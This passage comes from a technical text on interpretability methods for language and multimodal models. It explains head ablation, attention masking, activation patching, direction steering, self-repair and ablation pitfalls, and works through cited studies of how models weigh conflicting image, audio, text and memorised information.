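Researchers can also redirect heads instead of switching them off. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model follow whichever channel the user trusts. For each conflict between an image and a text, they ran the model with both sources, with only the image and with only the text. They then copied each head's output from the two single-source runs into the run with both sources. A head scored well only if the image-only copy moved the margin between the two answers towards the image's answer and the text-only copy moved it towards the text's. Using just 10 items, they picked the 30 highest-scoring heads out of more than 1,000 and called them arbitration heads.

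They then raised these heads' attention scores for the trusted channel and lowered them for the other. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that matched each source on a benchmark of 2,000 conflicts.

| Heads steered | Towards image: image answer | Towards image: text answer | Towards text: image answer | Towards text: text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 42.2 |
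| 30 random | 47.5 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 44.6 |
| 30 random, same layers | 54.8 | 34.9 | 38.5 | 50.6 |
| 30 lowest-ranked | 47.2 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.4 |
| Top 30 | 79.5 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 86.8 |
| All | 77.1 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 86.7 |

Steering 30 heads worked as well as steering all of them. Steering random heads from the same layers produced about a quarter of the gain in image answers, while steering random heads from any layer produced almost none. Using only the second control would therefore have slightly overstated the importance of the chosen heads.

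Pan and colleagues add 30 to the top head's attention scores for one channel and subtract 30 for the other. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so the ratio between the channels changes by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, and the head effectively stops reading the distrusted source. The model can still read that source through its other heads. The experiment shows that these heads can control which source the model follows, but a model might resolve conflicts differently without this intervention. Ablating the same heads would test whether the model relies on them to do so.

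Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how much the two tests can differ. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways, all based on attention to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 heads each time. They steered each set towards one picture in a grid of four, and separately blocked it from reading an image at all. For every set, they repeated both tests on at least 20 random sets from the same layers. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

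p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

With 20 random sets, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, and with a single random set it can't fall below 0.5.

None of the 12 chosen sets steered the model significantly better than its random sets. The random sets' scores, measured as differences in the probability of the correct answer, ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparison with a single random set could have made almost any chosen set look either special or useless. Kadir and Sonntag steered the model far more strongly than Pan and colleagues did, and a pilot with weaker steering suggested that some chosen sets might outperform random ones under that condition.

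Blocking gave a much clearer result. The best set lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.13, while 250 random sets had an average effect close to zero. Kadir and Sonntag also tried sets meant to cause general damage, including whole layers and 400 random heads, and these scored at most 0.025. Blocking the 100 heads that attended most to the image had no measurable effect.

### The same ablation before and after instruction tuning

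Whether a model needs a set of heads can also depend on how it was trained. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) asked models to classify words as living or nonliving and repeated each word with others in between. The earlier trials stayed in the prompt, so they formed an input channel. Ren and Wang measured priming, which is the margin of the correct label at a word's fourth appearance minus the margin at its first.

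One study compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. In two such pairs, it identified and ablated the 10 heads whose attention to a word's earlier appearances best predicted the word's priming.

| Model | Priming, all heads on | Top 10 ablated | 10 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
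| LLaMA3-8B instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

The base models lost about two thirds of their priming and the instruct models less than a tenth. Ren and Wang infer that both kinds of model look up earlier appearances, but that instruction tuning makes the answer depend much less on them.

Another possible explanation is that the ranking picked the wrong heads in the instruct models. Ren and Wang chose heads by the correlation between attention and priming, and these correlations were weak in the instruct models, below 0.12 in size. Ranking those models' heads by patching would help distinguish the two explanations. Priming may also include a general benefit from having more solved examples in the prompt, whichever words they contain.

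### What a successful ablation establishes

Lietzow and colleagues' ablation supports the claim that these models need these heads to give the remembered colour when they are shown a recoloured picture and asked what is usual. It doesn't support the broader claim that "the models use their stored knowledge", which would also cover prompts, tasks and components that the experiment didn't test.

Both of their questions make clear which source the answer should come from, so the experiment tests instructed reliance, not default reliance. The heads might even respond to the word "usually" whether or not there is a conflict. Lietzow and colleagues propose a factorial test of this, asking both questions about both ordinary and recoloured pictures. If the heads settle conflicts, their effect in the conflict case should be larger than the separate effects of question and picture would predict.

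An ablation that changes nothing is even weaker evidence. The ranking may have missed the important heads, the code may have a bug, or later components may have compensated for the loss (self-repair). Ren and Wang's instruct models still showed a priming of about 2 after losing their top 10 heads. A word's fourth appearance differs from its first only in the trials that come before it, so those models were still using the earlier trials in some other way.

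## Blocking or replacing the information that comes from one channel

Switching off an attention head removes everything the head carries, which may come from several channels. In the poverty question, a head that reads both the chart and the report would stop passing on information from both. The chart's content may also travel through dozens of other heads, so the answer could still depend on the chart after the ablation. To isolate the chart, an experimenter can leave every head on and block only its access to the chart's token positions, or let the heads read those positions but replace the vectors there.

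### Attention masking

A head at position r gives a score to each position c that it can read, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights:

α(r, c) = exp(score(r, c)) / Σₖ exp(score(r, k))

For each chosen pair of positions (r, c), attention masking sets r's attention score for c to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, r then takes in nothing from c. Researchers usually mask every head in a range of layers, so they don't need to know which heads carry the channel's information.

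Masking one channel increases the attention weight on the others, because the remaining weights still add up to 1. If a head puts 0.5 of its weight on the chart, 0.3 on the report and 0.2 on the question, masking the chart raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the increased weight on the report.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used masking to trace how models recall facts. For each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They then blocked attention from the last position to the subject, "Beats Music", in a sliding window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered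 the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject later.

The words "Beats Music" don't contain the answer, so the model has to supply "Apple" from its weights. Further experiments by Geva and colleagues suggest that early MLP layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, and that attention heads in later layers extract them from that vector. Masking can therefore block a route from stored knowledge, even though editing the prompt can't delete that knowledge. This route may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at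 that position than MLP layers do.

A mask on the last position blocks only the direct route. Any token between the chart and the last position may have read the chart in an earlier layer:

```
chart ------------ X -----------> last position   (blocked)
chart ----> question -----------> last position   (still open)
```

The figure 11.8 isn't in the question, but the vectors at the question's positions may contain it by the time the last position attends to them. Information from Lorup's private notes reached the verifier in the same way, through the vectors of the public statement.

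To block all information from the chart, an experimenter has to stop every later position from attending to it in every layer. The model then computes what it would have without the chart, except that the other tokens keep their original position numbers. This full mask has the same drawback as withholding the image, since the prompt may still refer to a chart that the model has no access to.

A partial mask tests one route from the channel to the answer. If masking that route changes the answer, the information was available and the model relied on that route. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the channel through another route.

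### Activation patching as causal mediation

Activation patching leaves the connections in place and changes the information they carry. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat an internal component as a mediator, a variable that passes on part of a cause's effect. When they changed the prompt "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", the probability of "he" as the next word divided by that of "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1.

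That change is the total effect of the edit. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter edits the prompt but holds the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had after the edit. Patching copies in that value, so it measures an indirect effect.

To see how the three relate in the toy model, suppose one head carries three quarters of the chart's contribution to the margin and other routes carry the rest. The report supports 14.8 throughout, and the experimenter redraws the chart to show 14.8 instead of 11.8.

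| Run | Chart in the prompt | Head's output comes from | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.8 | 11.8 run | −0.75 − 0.25 + 2 = 1 | |
| Total effect | 14.8 | 14.8 run | 0.75 + 0.25 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Direct effect | 14.8 | 11.8 run | −0.75 + 0.25 + 2 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Indirect effect | 11.8 | 14.8 run | 0.75 − 0.25 + 2 = 2.5 | 1.5 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the toy model is linear. In a real network they may not, although Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for gender bias.

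Some patches must succeed whatever the mechanism. Each layer works only from the vectors of the layer before, so copying a layer's vectors at every position from one run into another makes the model predict the same next token as in the first run. Copying only the last position's vector at the last layer does the same, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. These patches can't show where the model resolves a conflict. The layers and positions at which a patch starts or stops working are more informative.

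### Removing only the conflicting text

*Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined an input edit with patching to find out why audio-language models follow text that contradicts a recording. In one item, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, a written description reads "The sound is not constant", and the question is whether the sound is constant. A model that answers "no" may have processed the audio incorrectly, or it may have processed it correctly and followed the description anyway.

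To distinguish between these explanations, they ran each item twice with the same recording and question, once with the conflicting text and once without it. In both runs they measured a margin, defined as the score of the answer supported by the audio minus the score of the answer supported by the text. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on four tasks.

The models gave the audio's answer 97.9% of the time when the text agreed with the recording, 18.0% when the text conflicted with it, and 76.6% when the text was removed. On 64.1% of the conflict items, the margin favoured the audio's answer when the text was removed and the text's answer when it was included. Gao and colleagues conclude that on these items the evidence from the audio was available but the text overrode it.

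The 64.1% probably includes some lucky guesses. With the text removed, a model that got no information from the audio would still rank the audio's answer above the text's on about half the items. Accuracy without the text is better evidence that the models could recognize what was in the audio. With two possible answers, accuracy was 85.0% on questions about sounds and 96.5% on speech with an altered transcript. It was 75.9% on a choice between six vocal sounds, such as coughs and sighs, but only 48.9% on a choice between seven emotions, so many errors on the emotion task may come from failing to recognize the emotion in the audio.

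This test directly measures default reliance on the text because only the text changes. But it shows availability only for the run without the text, since the text might affect how the model processes the question about the sound.

Gao and colleagues partly filled this gap by probing one model, Qwen2-Audio, on one task. In the model's late layers, classifiers could decode the correct vocal sound about 90% of the time whether or not the conflicting text was present. But a classifier trained on runs without the text was only 8.7% accurate there when applied to runs with the text, below the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six sounds. The direction that normally carries the audio's answer may have carried the text's answer instead, while the correct sound remained decodable elsewhere in the vector.

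### Where the conflict appears depends on the layer

Gao and colleagues next copied vectors from the run without the text into the run with it, using items on which the model gave the audio's answer only when the text was absent. Copying the vectors at the last position before the answer recovered the audio's answer in 81% of cases on average, ranging from 50% on emotions to 98% on questions about sounds. This worked in a band of middle-to-late layers. Copying the vectors at the positions of the recording, or at those of the question and instructions, never recovered the audio's answer.

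The zero for the recording probably follows from the order of the prompt, so it doesn't show that the models processed the sound equally well in both runs. In the paper's sample prompt the recording comes first, and a position in these models can normally receive information only from earlier positions. The vectors for the recording would then be the same in both runs, and copying them from one run to the other would change nothing.

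The success at the last position also needs careful interpretation, because a patch there is bound to work if it comes late enough. In a check with other donors, patches from a different recording with the same correct answer recovered that answer in 380 of 432 cases across three models and two tasks. Donors with a different answer never did so in 768 attempts. By that stage, the vector seems to hold the answer the model is about to give, more than the details of the recording.

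In a separate test, Gao and colleagues patched the positions of the conflicting text, which always recovered the audio's answer at layer 0 and never did at layer 16. Patching the last position recovered it 0% of the time at layer 0, 7% at layer 16 and 100% at layer 29. At layer 16, then, neither site alone accounted for much of the text's effect. The influence had probably spread to positions in between, such as the question, and several positions may have held it at once. This is the leak in the diagram above. Someone who patched only those two sites at layer 16 would have found almost no reliance on the text.

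For each item, Gao and colleagues also compared the change that the patch made to the scores of the possible answers with the difference in those scores between the two unpatched runs. The average rank correlation was 0.93. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because a late patch at the last position feeds almost directly into the output. Still, it means that an experimenter who can obtain the answer scores could predict the direction of the patch's effect without access to the model's internals. Gao and colleagues used this to correct answers by blending the scores from the two runs. When both methods reduced accuracy on agreeing inputs by the same amount, blending raised accuracy on conflicting inputs by 34.1 points, compared with 6.7 for a prompt telling the model to prioritize the audio.

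In vision-language models, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they patched the last position. For nine of their ten models, they copied vectors from a run with an ordinary yellow banana into the run with the blue one. They chose a layer for each model based on where the pictured colour's score overtakes the remembered colour's, which happens on average between 36% and 71% of the way through the network.

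| Positions patched | Answers that switched from the pictured to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Image only | 51–84% |
| Text only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

The first row adds little, because patching every position at one layer amounts to swapping the picture, and the model then answers "yellow" as it would for any yellow banana. No patch ever moved an answer towards the unusual colour, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the effect runs one way. But the donor picture and stored knowledge both support yellow, so the patch could not have produced "blue", nor can it show how the model chooses between the two sources.

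The other rows show that, at these layers, the colour information that would decide the answer was still mostly at the image's positions. In most models, patching only those positions worked as well as patching all positions. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it produced only 70% as many switches, so some of the colour information had probably moved to the text's positions.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude too broadly that patching the last position, a common method for text-only models, fails in vision-language models. Lietzow and colleagues zeroed heads at the last position and found that those heads controlled the choice between pictured and remembered colours. Information starts at its own channel's positions and reaches the last position in later layers, so the same patch can fail in a middle layer and succeed in a late one. Testing several layers would show whether the nine models differ from the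 audio models or whether the two studies mainly patched different stages of the same process.

### Masking and patching together

Masking a route shows that it matters, and patching can then show how it matters. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, combined the two methods to study conflicts between a text and a model's stored knowledge. They gave vision-language models a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", and then asked where the building is. The question either named the building or showed a picture of it. They kept only items for which the model could identify the subject and recall the fact without the false statement.

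The models relied on memory more often when given a picture. When asked where a building was, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer in 2% of cases if the question named the building and in 83% if it showed a picture of it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference was much smaller on this question (22% and 35%) but large on the names of artists (4% and 52%). Gemma-3-27B showed little difference on any question.

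To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues took the smaller model in each of three families and measured the margin of the remembered answer over the false statement's answer. They first ablated the MLP layers at the positions of the name or picture, five layers at a time. This moved the margin strongly towards the false statement with pictures but had much less effect with names. The MLP layers therefore seem to supply the remembered answer when the input is a picture.

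However, a picture takes up many more tokens than a name, so the researchers disrupted more of the computation in the picture condition. Ablating early MLP layers in that condition might also stop the model from recognising the building, which would make the remembered fact unavailable. The models rarely gave an unrelated answer, but they could have failed to recognise the building and repeated the false statement instead.

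The masking experiment avoids most of this problem. Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the name or picture positions to the false statement, from the first layer up to a chosen one. The last position could still attend to the statement directly, so the mask removed only one of the statement's routes to the answer. The margin moved strongly towards the remembered answer with names but barely moved with pictures.

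They then repeated the mask but restored the outputs of the MLP layers at those positions to their values from the unmasked run. In causal mediation terms, this blocks the indirect effect through the MLP layers and leaves the direct effect of the mask. When the subject was a name, most of the shift disappeared. So for names, the false statement affects the models' answers largely by suppressing recall. Information from the statement reaches the name's positions early, and the MLP layers after that contribute less of the remembered fact.

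Paraselli and colleagues suspected that pictures escape this suppression because the models need more layers to recognise what a picture shows. They tested this with back-patching, which copies vectors from a later layer into an earlier one. They ran the model without the false statement, took the picture's vectors from the second half of the network, and inserted them at the first layer of a run with the statement, so that the model would start with the building already recognised. The rate of remembered answers fell, and it came close to the rate for names when the vectors came from late enough layers.

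Back-patching gives a layer vectors it does not normally receive, so the fall might also mean that the MLP layers could no longer recall the fact from those vectors. Most answers changed to the one in the false statement, which would happen under either explanation. To distinguish the two explanations, one could repeat the back-patch without any false statement and check whether the model still places the Eiffel Tower in France.

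Paraselli and colleagues found independent support by changing the prompt. They replaced the name in the false statement with a picture, so that it read "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". Remembered answers became less common in all three models when the question showed the same picture, and more common when the question used the name. A different photograph of the same building had a weaker effect. The models therefore seem to follow the statement more when it presents the subject in the same form as the question. An experimenter could also test this on a closed model.

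### Adding a direction and exchanging natural values

Researchers can also change a vector along a single direction instead of replacing all of it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) compares two ways of doing this.

Their prompts stated a false claim with high or low authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". A question about the grass's colour followed. To find an authority direction, they used prompts with true claims, so that context and memory agreed. At the last position, they subtracted the average vector for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority prompts.

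Adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts in Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects. But the amounts added and subtracted are several times larger than the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. Like Ji and colleagues' amplification, they therefore don't measure how much the direction contributes in an ordinary run.

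The second intervention keeps to values that occur naturally. Let s be the direction scaled to length 1, and let z = s·h be the position of vector h along it. To give a low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority twin, the researchers computed

h′ = h + (z_high − z_low) s

and left the rest of the vector unchanged. They did this at eight layers, and made the reverse exchange in the high-authority prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B these exchanges closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in how often the model followed the claim. The figure was 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanges along random directions closed almost none of it.

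A perfect exchange, in which each prompt behaved exactly like its twin, would score 200%, not 100%, because Shih and colleagues add the movement in both directions and divide by the original gap. If the natural rates are 90% and 14%, the gap is 76 points, and a score of 68% means about 52 points of movement in total, for example from 90% to 64% and from 14% to 40%. On average, the direction therefore accounted for about a third of the effect of authority in Qwen2.5-7B and about 15% in OLMo-2-7B. This supports the claim that the models rely on the direction, but most of the effect must come from something else.

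Exchanging more directions at once doesn't necessarily locate the rest of the effect. Adding a second direction at each layer raised the average share of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 69% on new items, but pairs of directions that Shih and colleagues fitted to shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 draws. Larger exchanges copy more of the other run, including information unrelated to authority, so they need controls of the same size.

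The direction also depended on the task. For questions about what an object is made of, a direction learned on that task closed 57% of the gap, while the one learned on colours closed only 9%. The values exchanged came from the materials task in both cases.

In a further test with facts about countries and US states, a direction learned on one set distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly on the other, with an AUC of at least 0.995. Exchanging values along this direction changed how often the model followed the claim by at most 4 percentage points, whereas the stated authority made a difference of 45 to 49 points. The vectors clearly contained information about the stated authority, but the experiment gives little sign that the model relied on this direction. This test is weaker than the one on colours because it changed one layer at a time, and single-layer exchanges had a smaller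 effect on colours too.

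## Why an ablation can give the wrong verdict

Shih and colleagues' last exchange changed almost nothing, either because the models did not rely on that direction or because the test was too weak to show that they did. The second case would be a false negative, where a component the model uses looks irrelevant. Interventions can also produce false positives, which make a component look necessary for following a channel when it isn't. The two errors have different causes and need different checks.

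### States that no prompt produces

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no prompt would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that models never trained on such states may respond to them erratically.

One cause is normalisation. Before a transformer turns its final vector into token scores (logits), it divides the vector by a number S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, which reduces S and makes every other contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model. On the tokens where the head mattered most, zeroing it reduced S every time, mean ablation did so 99% of the time, and resampling 91%. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head's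 own output had been raising it. Only the normalisation comes after that layer's heads, so rescaling must have caused the increase.

Zeroing can therefore make a helpful head look harmful, or make irrelevant content look essential, as with the latent thoughts in Kshirsagar's chess model. To check for this, one can repeat the ablation with mean or resampled values, and also hold S at its original value. A result that appears only with zeros may come from the unusual state rather than from the lost information.

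### A hook that removes the wrong thing

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a short piece of code that edits values while the model runs. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. The projection mixes all the heads together, so the first 64 numbers of the result don't belong to the first head. This is easy to miss because the result also has 768 numbers.

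Suppose a layer has two heads that produce a = 3 and b = 1, and its projection returns (a + b, a − b), or (4, 2). Zeroing the first output gives (0, 2), which doesn't remove the first head's effect because the second output still depends on both heads. Setting a to zero before the projection removes that effect and gives (1, −1).

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the wrong version in existing code and compared it with a corrected one. In the test, a copying task, GPT-2 small read four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two versions' results correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and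 the lists again did not overlap.

The methods typically disagreed by 0.067 per head. This is only about a sixth of the effect of the most important heads (0.412), though Huang calls the two comparable. But it is about twice the average head's effect of about 0.03, which explains why the rankings have so little in common.

This bug produces both kinds of error, because the ablation identifies the wrong heads and misses the right ones. Huang's code includes tests that catch the bug and confirm that the corrected hook zeroes only the chosen head's numbers before the projection, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

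### Lost reliance or general damage

With the corrected hook, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 discovery items and tested them on 100 others. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen five (p = 0.001). Huang zeroed the heads one at a time, so the result doesn't show the effect of zeroing all five together.

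The five heads could still be important for almost every task, because four of them are in the first two layers and every later layer builds on the output of those two. To check whether their effect was specific to copying, Huang also zeroed them on simple additions such as "Q: 7+5=". The log-probability of the correct sum fell by about 0.27, two thirds as much as that of the copied word. The drop for copying was larger by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference between the tasks (p = 0.078).

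Huang then ran a larger version with 500 items per task, having committed in advance to reporting any outcome. The five heads again had a larger effect than both kinds of random set, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The GPT-2 heads therefore affect copying, but there is little evidence that the effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 (p = 0.001), so a model can pass this test.

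Addition is an awkward comparison task because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong. A fall in the log-probability of the correct answer therefore shows that the model's predictions changed, but not that it lost an ability. For input channels, it is often better to ask about the same item in a way that requires another channel, as Lietzow and colleagues did by asking about a strawberry's usual colour and its pictured colour. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may come from the unusual state that zeroing creates.

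### A patch that opens an unused path

Patching can mislead even when the code is correct and the output changes exactly as predicted. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that, like Shih and colleagues' exchanges, copy the donor's value along a single direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. They illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which always equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

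We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. With an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, this changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output, as if v normally carried the input. But the patch used a difference in the disconnected first value to set the dormant second value to 2, which no input would do.

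Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like Li and Janson's about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP for a direction where swapping values between two prompts would make the model favour the wrong name. They did the same in the residual stream, where the signal should be. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

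| What they patched | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The MLP layer's last step compresses 3,072 values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. A search for a direction that changes the output can combine one of these disconnected dimensions with a dormant direction. Removing the disconnected part and patching again tests for this. Doing so eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. Patching the whole component is another useful check, and here it slightly increased the margin.

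The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because it changes the output. A direction calculated as the difference between two averages, like Shih and colleagues' authority direction, is safer because a dormant direction cancels out if both sets of prompts have the same average value along it.

One objection to the word "illusion" is that the direction that counts as the real carrier can depend on how one divides the vector. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their small network. With an input of 1, the part of the hidden vector along v contributes 1 to the output, and the rest contributes −1 + 1 = 0. One could therefore say that v carries the signal and the other parts cancel. They reply that in GPT-2 an equivalent redescription would have to mix activity from different components. Their results also suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP layer between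 two components that communicate, and they find it implausible that all these layers contain perfectly cancelling signals.

The disagreement matters less when the question is about reliance. The patch shows that changing this direction can change the answer, but the whole-layer patch suggests that the MLP layer doesn't normally pass on the signal.

### Floors and ceilings

The outcome measure alone can cause a false negative. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, so its accuracy could fall, but only if an ablation changed the model's first choice. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. Subtracting 0.412, the average effect of the chosen heads, lowers the probability to about 0.29, and the correct word may still be the most likely.

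Log-probabilities and margins avoid this problem, but averaging them can hide changes in individual answers. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave models labelled number pairs and asked them to label a new pair by the same hidden rule. In one test with Pythia-410M, zeroing a group of heads lowered the average margin of the correct label but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen when large losses on a few items outweigh small gains that correct the answer on others. Both measures are therefore worth reporting, along with the intact model's accuracy.

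### Self-repair

Later components can make up for an ablated one and so hide the model's reliance on it. In the toy model's conflict case, the chart contributes −1 to the margin and the report contributes +2. Suppose head A carries the report's contribution, and a later head B contributes +1.4 only when A's output is missing.

| Ablated | Chart | Head A | Head B | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
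| Nothing | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14.8 |
| A | −1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14.8 |
| A and B | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 11.8 |

Ablating either head alone leaves the answer at 14.8, although head A supplied everything the report contributed in the intact run. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the ablated head's own contribution. They use the logit of the correct token, but the calculation also works for the margin. Here it gives −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4, so head B restores 70% of the loss.

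McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured a similar proportion in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time. They compared each output's direct effect, which is what it adds to the top token's logit with everything else fixed, with the total effect of removing it. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

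The 70% includes two different processes. In one, a backup such as head B takes over. In the other, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, a later component normally removes part of what an earlier one wrote. Suppose head A adds 2 to the margin and a later MLP layer subtracts 1.4 in response. Ablating A also stops the subtraction, so the margin again falls by only 0.6 and the formula again gives 1.4. But nothing has taken over from A, and 0.6 accurately measures its net contribution. Recording the later component's contribution in both runs distinguishes the two processes. A backup's contribution rises from about zero, whereas an eraser's rises from a negative value towards zero. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that erased less.

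Erasure also seems to be common without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven open-weight model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output tended to reinforce that contribution instead of opposing it, especially early in the network. They caution that this was an extreme intervention and that the reinforcement may have a separate cause. GPT-2, which supplied much of the evidence on how ablations fail, was one of the two families without the reversal pattern, so newer models may compensate differently.

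Normalisation can also look like self-repair. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2. They show that if nothing but the normalisation responds to the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S′ is the value of S after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02 (invented figures). The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce nearly all the apparent repair in their example. Across many layers, they estimate that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough.

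Rescaling affects the margin between two answers less, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor. A 2% increase adds only 0.02 to a margin of 1. This is another reason to measure the margin instead of the score of one answer.

Researchers can't correct for self-repair with a fixed multiplier, because the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. Researchers could ablate the backups as well, but these can be hard to find. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M did most to repair the loss of one head, and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair on each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. They expect self-repair to be less of a problem for searches that only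 need to identify important heads, because repair was usually incomplete and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they should still stand out. Errors are more likely to affect borderline heads.

### Redundancy and cancellation

A model can also spread a function over many components that are all active at once, as with the heads that Lietzow and colleagues ablated in Qwen-VL 7B. This resembles overdetermined inputs. Ablating components together can check for this, but only if the group contains components that could replace each other.

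*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows why the choice of group matters. It tests GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence about two people that Makelov and colleagues used, with 16 possible names. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many features, produced 1,024 features for the last position at layer 9. Some were strongly active when a particular name was the correct answer and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name. Removing one of these features lowered the correct name's margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts about the feature's name and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing the 15 most selective features together left 98.4% of answers correct and lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, because the model has redundant pathways.

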